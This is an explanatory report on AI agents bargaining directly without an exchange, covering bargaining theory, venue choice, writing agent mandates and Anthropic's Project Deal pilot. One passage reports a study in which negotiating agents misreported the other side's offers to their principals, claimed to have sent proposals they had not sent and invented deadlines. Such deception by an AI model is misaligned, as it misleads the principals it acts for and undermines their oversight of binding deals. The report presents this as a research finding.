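# Direct negotiation between AI agents without an exchange: how it works, how it fails and how it can be audited

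## What an exchange does, and what AI agents do without one

In direct negotiation between AI agents, two programs, each acting for a different person or firm, bargain over the price and terms of a deal by messaging each other. No stock exchange, auction house or other third party sets the rules or matches the two sides. The programs run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they can bargain in ordinary prose over almost anything, such as a used bicycle, a supply contract or the due date of an invoice. An exchange is a useful comparison because it does, in public and under written rules, most of what two bargaining agents must do for themselves or go without.

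A flour mill needs 100 tonnes of wheat in March. On a futures exchange, the mill's broker enters an order to buy that quantity for March delivery at no more than $260 a tonne. The order contains little else, because the exchange has already fixed the grade of the wheat, the places of delivery and the method of payment. A matching program compares the order with the sell orders on file and pairs it with the cheapest, at $236. Moments later, everyone in the market can see that wheat traded at $236. The mill does not learn who the seller is and does not need to know.

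Now suppose the mill hands the job to an AI agent, which asks a grain merchant's agent what 100 tonnes in March would cost. The merchant's agent asks $250 and mentions a discount for early payment. The mill's agent replies that the protein content looks low for bread flour and offers $225. After a few more messages, they agree on $230, delivered to the mill's gate, with payment in 30 days. Only the two firms know the price. AI agents haggled in this way in *Project Deal* (2026), an in-house pilot at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

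### The jobs of an exchange

American law sets out the jobs a futures exchange must do to keep its licence. Before any trade, the exchange decides who may trade on it, subject to access requirements that the CFTC (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator) finalised in 2012. It also writes the contract. Under the U.S. Code it must publish the contract's terms and the rules by which its platform matches orders, so the mill can read in advance what it will receive and how the platform will rank its order.

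An exchange matches orders by a rule, commonly ranking them by price and then by time of arrival, so a trader's persuasiveness or stubbornness doesn't affect the result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a "competitive, open, and efficient market" for executing trades, and requires the exchange to publish settlement prices, volume and open interest (the number of contracts still outstanding) every day.

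After the trade, someone has to make sure that the wheat and the money arrive. The 2012 rules, which GovInfo publishes, provide for mandatory clearing. A clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the mill, so the mill still has its contract if the seller goes bankrupt in February. The clearing house collects a deposit, called margin, from both sides and can spread the loss from a default over its members.

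The exchange also keeps records and watches for abuse. One would-be exchange promised in its CFTC filing to staff a control desk during market hours and to store every order and trade so that it could later reconstruct the full history. Monitoring achieves little without the power to intervene, so the U.S. Code requires exchanges to have emergency authority to suspend trading, close out positions and demand extra margin.

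Without the exchange, several of these jobs pass to the two parties. The mill or its agent has to find a merchant, check that the merchant exists and that its agent is authorized to commit it, draft the terms and keep the messages. This is more work, but it lets the parties agree on terms that no standard contract offers, such as delivery to a particular mill's gate on a Tuesday.

The remaining jobs go undone. Nobody publishes the price, so two mills can pay different amounts for the same wheat on the same morning without either finding out. Nobody guarantees settlement unless the parties pay a bank or an insurer to do it. Nobody routinely sees both sides' messages, and nobody can halt trading. An agent buying wheat can at least look up the exchange's price and cite it in the negotiation, but a folding bicycle or an office-cleaning contract has no exchange price.

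### Arrangements in between

Most trade, including much of finance, falls between these two extremes. Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that most corporate and municipal bonds, swaps and foreign exchange are traded in private deals between a customer and a dealer. The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of how much they leave to bargaining.

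| Arrangement | What the two sides still bargain over | How the price forms | Who sees the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | Everything | Offers and counter-offers | The two parties |
| Classifieds site | Everything except where to meet | Offers and counter-offers, starting from an advertisement | The asking price is public, the final price usually private |
| Over-the-counter (OTC) dealer market | Price and quantity, sometimes other terms | A customer approaches dealers one at a time | The two parties, and the public later if the law requires reporting |
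| Request for quote | Very little | Several dealers bid once and the best bid wins | The customer sees all bids, each dealer its own |
| Posted price | Nothing | The seller names it | Anyone who looks |
| Exchange | Nothing | A matching rule pairs orders | Everyone |

The over-the-counter (OTC) dealer market is the closest human precedent for direct bargaining between agents. Dealers buy and sell on their own account, and a customer who wants a better price has to find another dealer. According to research surveyed by Aldridge, dealers offer a seller a lower price if they infer that other dealers have already turned that seller away. Dealers' markups on municipal bonds fall steeply as trades get larger, so private investors, who usually make small trades, pay the most. Post-trade reporting, which requires the price of a private deal to be published once it is made, has helped customers somewhat.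 The cost of trading American corporate bonds fell when a reporting system called TRACE began to publish their prices.

In a request for quote, the customer adds competition by sending the same request to several dealers at once, which turns a private negotiation into a small sealed-bid auction. Customers in one much-studied swap market typically ask only a few dealers. A dealer who wins against many rivals has reason to fear that it misjudged the price, so dealers bid more cautiously when more of them compete. Asking many dealers also reveals to the market what the customer is about to do.

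A posted price removes haggling. It is quick, and the buyer gains nothing by bluffing, but the seller loses every customer who would have paid more than the goods cost to supply and less than the posted price.

These forms can also be combined. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a student project in which the venue's matching algorithm first compares a seller's stock with a buyer's needs on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. The system opens a "negotiation room" only if the two overlap, and one agent for each side then negotiates the remaining terms there.

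### How a language-model agent bargains

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as "autonomous systems that perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". The part that does the reasoning is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Because a model alone only produces text, a developer makes an agent by wrapping the model in ordinary software that stores instructions, feeds in new messages and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending a reply, checking a stock level or placing an order.

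A negotiation runs as a loop. The software puts the instructions at the top of the model's input, such as "buy 100 tonnes of wheat for March and pay no more than $260", and adds the latest message from the other side. The model generates a reply, often after some working notes that the other side never sees, and the software sends it. The software then adds the other side's answer to the input, and the cycle repeats until the two sides agree, one walks away or a preset number of rounds runs out.

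The working notes can be real preparation. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from MIT's business school, reports that the creator of the winning agent in a negotiation contest had instructed it to analyse its role, weigh each issue and set walk-away thresholds before it started to bargain.

This loop has nothing like an exchange's matching program. When a broker enters a buy order with a limit of $260, the program compares two numbers and cannot fill the order at $261. In a basic agent, the same limit is one sentence in a growing body of text, and it holds only if the model's replies respect it. A developer can choose to add a separate check in code. It is also less clear when an agent has accepted an offer. "Sounds good, let me confirm the delivery date" may or may not be a deal, and the two sides have no rulebook to settle the question.

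The wheat deal illustrates a few terms from economics and law that describe such a conversation. The mill and the merchant are *principals*, the parties for whom the agents bargain, and each is the other's *counterparty*. The *mandate* is what a principal authorises its agent to do: the goal, the price limits, the terms it may accept and its power to commit.

The mill's *reservation price*, the most it will pay, is $260 a tonne. Say the merchant's, the least it will accept, is $220. The gap of $40 a tonne, or $4,000 on 100 tonnes, is the *surplus*, and the price decides who gets it:

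| Price per tonne | Mill's share of the surplus | Merchant's share |
|---|---|---|
| $230 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $240 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $255 | $500 | $3,500 |

Both firms gain at any of these prices, so a deal alone is weak evidence that an agent did its job well. If the mill could pay only $210, there would be no surplus to divide, and the right result would be no deal.

The reservation prices are also *private information*, since only the mill knows that its limit is $260 and only the merchant knows that its limit is $220. The merchant may also know other things the mill doesn't, such as that part of the wheat got damp in storage. Each side has reason to hide what it knows and to bluff about its limit, and if both bluff too hard they can miss a deal that would have gained them $4,000 between them.

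### Where agents bargain in late 2026

In most of the AI negotiation that companies use today, an agent negotiates with a human. The best-known vendor of such software is Pactum. Fortune (2021) described its market as the "long tail" of supplier contracts, each too small to occupy a large company's negotiators. Pactum says the buyer's staff set price thresholds, ranges of terms and strategies, the software negotiates with the supplier, and a human buyer takes over when a case needs judgment. Pactum's co-founder told Fortune that a customer such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal, but this was the company's own estimate.

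MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives larger figures. It reports that the shipping company Maersk used automated negotiations for $1 billion of spending a year and saved 7% to 8%, and that Walmart International had automated negotiations over more than $7 billion of spending. But these "automated negotiations" include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against one another and no agent haggles, so the totals don't measure bargaining by AI.

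The MIT press release makes the stronger claim that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) repeats it and adds that the terms are binding. The sources are a business school's press office and a trade outlet reporting on its release. A statement from the companies would be stronger evidence, especially on whether any supplier used an agent of its own. The general claim is at least plausible for Walmart, since the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* also describes the retailer as starting with certain product categories and then quickly expanding.

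On the public evidence, bargaining with an agent on each side is still limited to experiments and demonstrations. The MIT contest ran more than 180,000 negotiations, but all were set scenarios in which nobody bought anything. Project Deal involved real goods, and in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) agents traded books for employees in six offices. In both cases, one company had set up the market for its own staff.

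Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) says that agents able to complete transactions are "not practical yet, even today", because people do not trust them with payments or binding prices. Cognizant, an IT services firm, was presenting its own remedy, so it had some reason to stress the problem. In its later demonstration, described in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a personal agent deals with a hotel's agent, but fixed code still settles the price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes true multiagent systems as "still in their infancy".

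News about "agentic commerce" often fails to distinguish agents that negotiate from agents that only buy. Under x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, an agent requests a paid resource, such as a data set, and the server replies with its payment terms. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), an intermediary settles it, and the server releases the resource. Aldridge classes this as a posted price, meaning the agent either pays or leaves. A rise in such payments would not be evidence that agents were bargaining more.

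Much of the rest is plans and forecasts. Choudary's *Agents* (2026) says new consumer agents can search, evaluate and "eventually" transact. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) says buyers' and suppliers' agents "may eventually" negotiate the timing of payments. The Insider's Russian-language article *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about agents that would negotiate prices, refunds and employment contracts for their users. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

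The research firm Gartner predicts that $15 trillion of business purchases will pass through AI agents by 2028, the largest figure in circulation. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* cites this prediction in making an investor's case for the field. Gartner expects the spending to flow through what it calls "AI agent exchanges", so it is not predicting that agents will trade without an exchange.

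## Choosing between direct bargaining and a trading venue

When a company sends its agent straight to a supplier, the two agents will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both sides. Economists proved in 1983 that no set of bargaining rules can prevent this altogether. Most of those deals would go through on a venue with enough traders, but the venue usually fixes the terms in advance and may charge high fees.

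### Why two bargainers lose good deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest possible trade, with one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's figure. They proved that no procedure for settling such a trade can meet all of these requirements at once:

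- *Efficiency*: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- *Incentive compatibility*: neither side expects to gain by misstating its valuation if the other is honest.
- *Voluntary participation*: each side, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- *Budget balance*: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.

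The proof assumes that the two valuations are statistically independent, that both sides care only about their average gain, and that each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval. The two intervals must also overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether there is a surplus. The proof doesn't apply if, for example, everyone knows that wheat costs the merchant between $200 and $230 a tonne and is worth between $250 and $280 to the mill. The two firms can then fix a price of $240 and trade every time without losing any surplus.

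The theorem can also fail when only a few valuations are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's valuation is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. If each valuation could also fall anywhere in between, even with a small probability, no procedure would allow them all.

Getting both sides to state their true values can require a subsidy. Suppose a buyer values an object at $60 and a seller values it at $45. The buyer will state its true value only if doing so doesn't raise the price it pays. One solution is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value, $45, and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, $60. Neither side can then improve its own price by lying, and every worthwhile trade goes through, but someone else has to cover the $15 difference.

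If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, this contribution averages $16.67 per pairing. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme can work with a smaller contribution. The average surplus per pairing is also $16.67, so the outsider would have to pay in as much as the trades are worth.

Without an outside party, what each side says has to affect the price it gets. The buyer therefore understates its value and the seller overstates its cost. When the true surplus is small, the buyer's offer ends up below the seller's and they don't trade.

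A more skilful negotiator can't escape this, because the proof covers every bargaining procedure, including a long exchange of messages between two language models. It relies on the *revelation principle*. Suppose each trader tells its valuation to an assistant, who then bargains exactly as the trader would have. If the trader could gain by lying to the assistant, its original strategy can't have been its best. Any stable outcome of a bargaining game is therefore also the outcome of a procedure in which both sides report honestly, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to rule out efficiency for those procedures.

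An AI agent is a real version of the imaginary assistant. If a developer built agents that never bluff about their limits, a mill that can afford $260 a tonne would have a reason to tell its agent that its limit is $240.

Aldridge's survey of market design lists the options as giving up exact efficiency, budget balance, voluntary participation or truthfulness. Giving up truthfulness doesn't help preserve efficiency because, by the revelation principle, any efficient outcome that agents could reach through strategic bluffing could also be reached through honest reporting. The survey's example, a posted price, also loses worthwhile trades.

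### How much they lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out the size of the loss for one simple game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose again that the buyer's value and the seller's cost each fall anywhere between $0 and $100 with equal likelihood. The game then has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which

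- the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and
- the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus $25.

The buyer that values the object at $60 bids $48.33, and the seller whose cost is $45 asks $55. They don't trade, so they lose the $15 surplus a trade would have created. If the buyer had valued the object at $80, it would have bid $61.67 and the two would have traded at $58.33.

The buyer does better by shading its bid to $48.33 than by bidding the full $60. Against sellers who follow the equilibrium strategy, an honest bid of $60 would succeed 52.5% of the time and earn an average of $8.75 on each success, or $4.59 per attempt. The shaded bid succeeds only 35% of the time but earns an average of $17.50 on each success, or $6.13 per attempt. If sellers honestly asked exactly their cost, the same buyer would do best by bidding even lower, at $40, so a custom of honest offers wouldn't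 last.

The two sides trade only when the bid is at least as high as the ask, which here requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's cost by at least $25. That happens in 28% of pairings, although a worthwhile trade exists in 50%. The missed trades would have had an average surplus of about $12, against $50 for the completed ones, so the two sides still capture 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can capture more in this example.

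The same example can be used to compare sealed offers with two alternatives. One is a price fixed in advance at $50, which each side can accept or refuse. The other is a broker that both sides must trade through and that sets its terms to maximise its own profit.

| Arrangement | Pairings that trade | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 100% |
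| Sealed offers, midpoint price | 28% | 84% |
| Price fixed at $50 | 25% | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | 12.5% | 50%, half of it kept by the broker |

A fixed price does almost as well as bargaining here, without the effort. More generally, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss from private information is at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

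The broker is the worst arrangement because it can make money only by keeping a margin between what the buyer pays and what the seller gets. It lets them trade only if the surplus is at least $50. After the broker's cut, the buyer and seller together keep a quarter of the possible gains, far less than they would keep by bargaining directly. A venue with no competitors could put its users in the same position.

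The 84% isn't guaranteed either. Sealed-offer bargaining has infinitely many equilibria, and *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) finds that their efficiency ranges from the best achievable down to zero. In the worst case, every buyer bids $0 and every seller asks $100, and no buyer or seller can gain by changing only its own offer.

People seem to avoid this trap. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* describes eight experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the equilibrium above predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), each subject's offers over 50 rounds also matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution well. These results don't show that two language models would settle on the same strategies.

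Most real negotiations run over several rounds, so part of the loss comes from delay. A buyer with a low limit can make that limit credible only by holding out longer than a buyer with a high limit would. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the two sides reveal what they know gradually, and they do so faster when they lose more by waiting. AI agents can send another message with almost no effort, so they may have less reason to settle quickly than human purchasing managers, unless their principals face a deadline.

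### What a crowd of traders changes

A buyer bargaining with only one seller risks losing the deal if it bids less than the item is worth to it, but it has no rival buyers. In a market with many traders, a low bid can lose the trade to another buyer, and it has little effect on the price anyway.

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed a rule under which honesty is the best policy whatever the other traders do, and which sacrifices at most one worthwhile trade. The rule ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up, then pairs them off:

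| Pair | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $10 | $80 |
| 2 | $80 | $25 | $55 |
| 3 | $70 | $35 | $35 |
| 4 | $60 | $45 | $15 |
| 5 | $20 | $50 | None |

Four pairs could gain by trading. The rule first tries a price of $35, halfway between the fifth pair's figures. The fourth seller wouldn't accept that, so the rule drops the fourth pair and uses its figures as prices. The top three buyers pay $60 each, and the top three sellers receive $45 each. None of these six can get a better price by lying, because the prices come from a pair that doesn't trade. Dropping the fourth pair loses $15 of a possible $185 in gains. With a thousand pairs, losing the least valuable trade would hardly matter.

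However, the buyers have paid $15 more per trade than the sellers have received, so the venue is left holding $45. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that this leftover sometimes takes up almost all the gains from trade. They designed an alternative in which the payments balance exactly.

Ordinary exchanges can work well without such a careful rule. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) analysed a simpler auction in which buyers can still gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, and concluded that this has a negligible effect on efficiency even in small markets.

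Traders may not need to be intelligent. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. These "zero-intelligence" traders captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Because of the restriction, a buyer who values the goods at $90 draws its bids from a wider range than one who values them at $30, so it more often makes the winning bid. The market's rules then match it with whoever is offering the lowest price.

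The restriction on loss-making trades is essential. According to Aldridge, random traders did much worse without it. The experimenters imposed it on the traders, but a real exchange can't stop a mill from overpaying for wheat, because it doesn't know what the wheat is worth to that mill. An AI agent on an exchange would therefore still need a firm price limit of its own.

Aldridge adds that the result depends on the traders making independent mistakes. If thousands of agents run on the same language model, they may all misjudge a price in the same direction, and the market's rules wouldn't cancel the error out. Sunder himself later drew a narrower lesson in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), where he says that simulations with simple artificial traders show that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

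Aldridge concludes that markets need some centralised mechanism to recover the trades that two-party bargaining loses. That is right if the mechanism brings in more traders. A venue that handles one buyer and one seller at a time is limited by the same theorem as two parties bargaining on their own. An arbiter with well-chosen rules could still help them avoid the worst equilibria, but in the example above it couldn't get them past 84%.

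### Search costs and the power of dealers

Over-the-counter markets have many traders, but each customer deals with one dealer at a time. Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen modelled this in 2005 as a search problem. In their model, as Aldridge summarises it, the dealer's margin depends partly on how hard it is for the customer to find someone else to trade with and on the two sides' relative bargaining power. Margins narrow when customers can reach more dealers.

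Suppose a private investor needs an hour, worth $50, to get another quote. A dealer who knows this can charge almost $50 more than its rivals before the investor has reason to look elsewhere. $50 is 0.5% of a $10,000 bond trade but only 0.005% of a $1 million trade. This is one plausible reason markups on municipal bonds are highest for small trades, as Green, Hollifield and Schürhoff found in 2007. Large customers are also more likely to know the going price and to bring repeat business.

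Patience also affects how the surplus is divided. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides who both know the surplus take turns making offers, and the side that loses less by waiting gets more of it. If each round of delay reduces the deal's remaining value by 20% for the mill but only 5% for the merchant, the mill gets about 21% of the surplus, even if it makes the first offer. Using an agent that never tires doesn't remove this disadvantage if its principal runs out of flour on Friday.

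AI agents should weaken the power that dealers have because customers find it hard to compare quotes. An agent can ask twenty merchants for a quote in the time a person needs to write one email, and it can do so as easily for a $200 purchase as for a $2 million one. Small customers have the most to gain, because the effort of searching is largest relative to the value of a small trade. Buyers gain less if sellers can tell that they are shopping around and respond with worse quotes, as bond dealers already do with customers whom other dealers have turned away.

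### The case for direct bargaining

Having many traders on a venue helps only if they want to trade the same thing. Nobody else has the mill's loading bay, and perhaps only two cleaning firms serve a given office building. With so few possible partners, a venue can't offer much more competition than the parties can find on their own.

Direct bargaining can also create surplus that the parties would not get on an exchange. Suppose paying 60 days after delivery is worth $3 a tonne to the mill and costs the merchant $1 a tonne. By agreeing to late payment and adjusting the price, the two can share an extra $2 a tonne. An exchange contract with fixed payment terms does not allow this. The same applies to delivery dates, warranties and the right to cancel.

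The theorem is of little use for judging how well such bargaining works, because it covers only a single object and a price. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) extend the setting to two assets, which they call a minimal departure from the classical one, and already need three private numbers to describe each side. A supply contract may involve dozens of such numbers. With more terms to negotiate, the two sides have more ways to find a surplus but can also hide more from each other.

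Confidentiality is another reason to deal privately. A mill that publicly bids for a year's supply of wheat tells every merchant that the price is about to rise. A seller in financial trouble may not want competitors to know it is clearing its warehouse.

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) offers a formal argument for this kind of secrecy. It compares a public exchange, where traders can see all waiting orders, with a *dark pool*, which uses the same matching rules but hides orders until they trade. Traders in the model care about the price, how long they wait and a fixed fee. On the public exchange, they study the waiting orders and delay or rush their own to get a better place in the queue. This changes who gets what but creates no value, and the time spent waiting is wasted. In the dark pool, traders can't time their orders this way because they can't see the others.

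In a simulation with 20,000 traders, the dark pool produced 17% more total benefit than the public exchange. A third design, which collects orders and matches them together at set intervals, produced the least because it makes even the most urgent trader wait. The proof that dark pools do better applies only when markets are moderately busy, valuations are fairly similar and completed trades are reported promptly.

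This result warrants caution because it comes from a preprint and rests on Aldridge's own model. Aldridge also discloses an affiliation with AbleBlox, which is developing a dark-pool design. The proof and the simulation are hard to reconcile. In the proof, the advantage of hiding orders grows without limit as the market gets busier, but in the simulation it shrinks from about 0.095 to 0.022 on the model's scale. Aldridge also cites a contrary 2014 finding by Iyer and colleagues that a dark pool can drive traders out of both markets and reduce the overall benefit.

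A dark pool is still a venue, with many traders, common rules and a program that matches their orders. If the result holds, the model supports keeping orders secret before a trade, but it doesn't show that two agents do better without a venue.

### A test for a particular deal

A principal can usually choose by asking a few practical questions before its agent sends the first message.

| Question | Favours a venue | Favours direct bargaining |
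|---|---|---|
| How many others would buy or sell the same thing now? | Many | One or two |
| What do the parties still have to settle? | Price and quantity | Delivery, quality, payment or other terms |
| Is there clearly a surplus? | Uncertain, and probably small | Almost certainly, and large |
| What would others learn from a public order? | Nothing useful | Enough to move the price |
| What does another quote cost, compared with the deal? | A lot | Very little |
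| What happens if the other side defaults? | Serious harm | A loss the principal can bear or insure |

A hundred tonnes of standard wheat for March belongs on the exchange by almost every criterion in the table. An office-cleaning contract suits direct bargaining, because the firms have to agree on hours, rooms and standards as well as a price. A used folding bicycle falls in between, because a classifieds site can bring in several buyers, but one of them still has to haggle with the seller. The criteria conflict for a large block of bonds, because a public order may move the price, while approaching a single dealer gives that dealer too much power. Asking a handful of dealers for quotes is a reasonable compromise.

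The two arrangements also work together. If wheat trades at $236 a tonne on the exchange and haulage from its warehouse to the mill costs $8 a tonne, the mill has no reason to pay a merchant more than $244 for the same wheat at its gate, even if it could afford $260. If the merchant would have to spend $8 a tonne hauling its wheat to the warehouse, it has no reason to accept less than $228. Both firms can see that a direct deal would save $16 a tonne in haulage, so there is little risk that bluffing will hide the surplus. They could simply agree on the exchange price of $236.

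This works only while enough other people keep trading in public. According to Aldridge's survey, European regulators found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders in Europe's periodic stock auctions took their price from somewhere else. Private deals between agents could use exchange prices in the same way, but if most of the wheat trade moved into private messages, the $236 would come from fewer and fewer trades and be a less useful guide to what the mill's wheat should cost.

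## Briefing the agent and choosing the model

Once the mill decides to deal directly with a merchant, someone there has to write the agent's mandate. It has to cover much more than the quantity and price in an exchange order, including the other terms of the deal, which facts the agent may reveal and when it should stop.

### What a mandate contains

A usable mandate for the wheat purchase might look like this:

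| Part | The mill's instruction | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get 100 tonnes of bread wheat to the mill by 20 March at the lowest total cost | The agent wins a low price for wheat that arrives in April |
| Reservation price | Pay no more than $260 a tonne delivered, or the exchange price plus $8 haulage if that is lower | The agent pays more than the wheat would cost elsewhere |
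| Acceptable substitutes | Take anything from 95 to 110 tonnes, and accept slightly lower protein for at least $6 a tonne off | The agent rejects a good offer over a trivial mismatch, or buys wheat that won't make bread |
| Non-price terms | Count payment after 60 days as worth $3 a tonne | The agent gives up a valuable term for a small discount |
| Disclosure | Mention the exchange price and the delivery date, but not the price limit or the mill's remaining stock | The merchant learns how badly the mill needs the wheat |
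| Questions to the principal | Ask before agreeing to a deposit, a penalty or any term not listed here | The agent commits the mill to something nobody there considered |
| Walking away | Stop at noon on Thursday if no acceptable offer has arrived, and report back | The agent talks on until it takes a bad deal or the mill runs out of wheat |

The price limit is easy to get wrong. The mill can afford $260 a tonne, but its agent should refuse anything above $244, the cost of buying on the exchange and hauling the wheat home. The exchange price moves during the day, so a formula, such as the current exchange price plus haulage, works better than a fixed number.

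The brief needs to put a money value on non-price terms. A buyer's agent told only that "good payment terms are important" can't work out whether to prefer $232 a tonne with payment in 30 days or $234 with payment in 60. If the extra month is worth $3 a tonne to the buyer, the $234 offer is better by $1 a tonne.

Deciding what to disclose is harder, because some facts help the other side find a better deal and others only help it charge more. A buyer's agent in Project Deal advertised for a bicycle, saying it had "up to $100" to spend. Every participant had a budget of $100, so sellers could see that this buyer was willing to spend all of it on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for only $75, but a tougher one could have started at $100. But agents can also lose money by saying too little. If neither agent brings up payment dates, the mill and the merchant miss the $2 a tonne they could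 gain from later payment. The mill's agent can ask for 60 days without revealing that they are worth $3.

The safest way to prevent an agent from revealing a fact is to leave that fact out of its input. The agent needs a price limit to bargain, but it doesn't need to know how many days of stock the mill has left.

### When the agent should ask

A mandate can't cover everything a merchant might propose, so the agent will sometimes need to consult its principal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such consultation in 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight models. In one version, the agent received a written description of its principal's preferences and then bargained alone. In the other, it had to learn the same preferences by asking the principal, played by another language model. It could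 consult the principal before and during the talks and needed the principal's consent to close a deal. The other side's agent worked from a written description in both versions.

Agents with a principal to consult earned 13.7% more on average. When the principal gave real answers only before the negotiation began, the gain was 7.0%. When it answered everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. Answering questions only at the start therefore seems to produce about half the gain of staying available throughout.

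The gains varied widely by game, reaching 35.8% in haggling over the price of a single good and 25.9% in splitting $100. Pan and colleagues found no reliable gain in two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Players do well in those games partly by spotting trades that benefit both sides, so the consulted agents may mostly have been taking a larger share from the other side. If so, part of the advantage would vanish when both principals were on call.

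Consultation also led agents to mistreat their own principals in 14.3% of games, for example by misreporting the other side's offer, claiming to have sent a proposal they hadn't sent or inventing a deadline. Misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled. Neither kind of misconduct was associated with better results. The principals were simulated, so people might react differently, but a buyer at the mill should still read the merchant's actual offer before consenting to a deal, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

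Too many questions also defeat the purpose of having an agent. Anthropic says in *Trustworthy agents* that users of its products sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Its programming tool, Claude Code, therefore has a mode that shows the user a whole plan to edit and approve before work starts. For the wheat purchase, the plan could contain the opening offer, the concessions the agent expects to make and the terms it intends to trade. The agent would then consult the user again only if the talks departed from the plan.

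A principal that wants still more control can do the bargaining itself. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI in the roles of adviser, coach and delegate, and only a delegate needs a mandate to commit the principal to a deal.

### Project Deal

Most experiments on AI bargaining use imaginary goods. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents traded its employees' real belongings, and it published the results in April 2026. The 69 participants were volunteers from its San Francisco office. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought or sold.

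Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, where software prompted them in random order to advertise something, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and agents closed deals without asking for consent. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend this for real use.

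Four copies of the market ran side by side. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which of the four markets would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

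Random assignment lets researchers compare the same person or item under different models. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
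| Price of the same item, sold once by each model | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was the seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price in this market was $12, so a couple of dollars mattered. Each participant in the real market bought or sold about five times. At roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker model would have cost a participant about $13 over the same number of trades, and it also made fewer trades.

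In the most striking example, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus, which opened at $60 and drew several bidders, and for $35 with Haiku, which opened at $40 and then came down. The average price gap between the two models was far smaller.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 effect in the table. The table's figure compares prices for the same items, while the raw averages probably reflect different goods as well as different models. Even the $2.45 could be too high, because the deals that took place weren't chosen at random, and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising ones.

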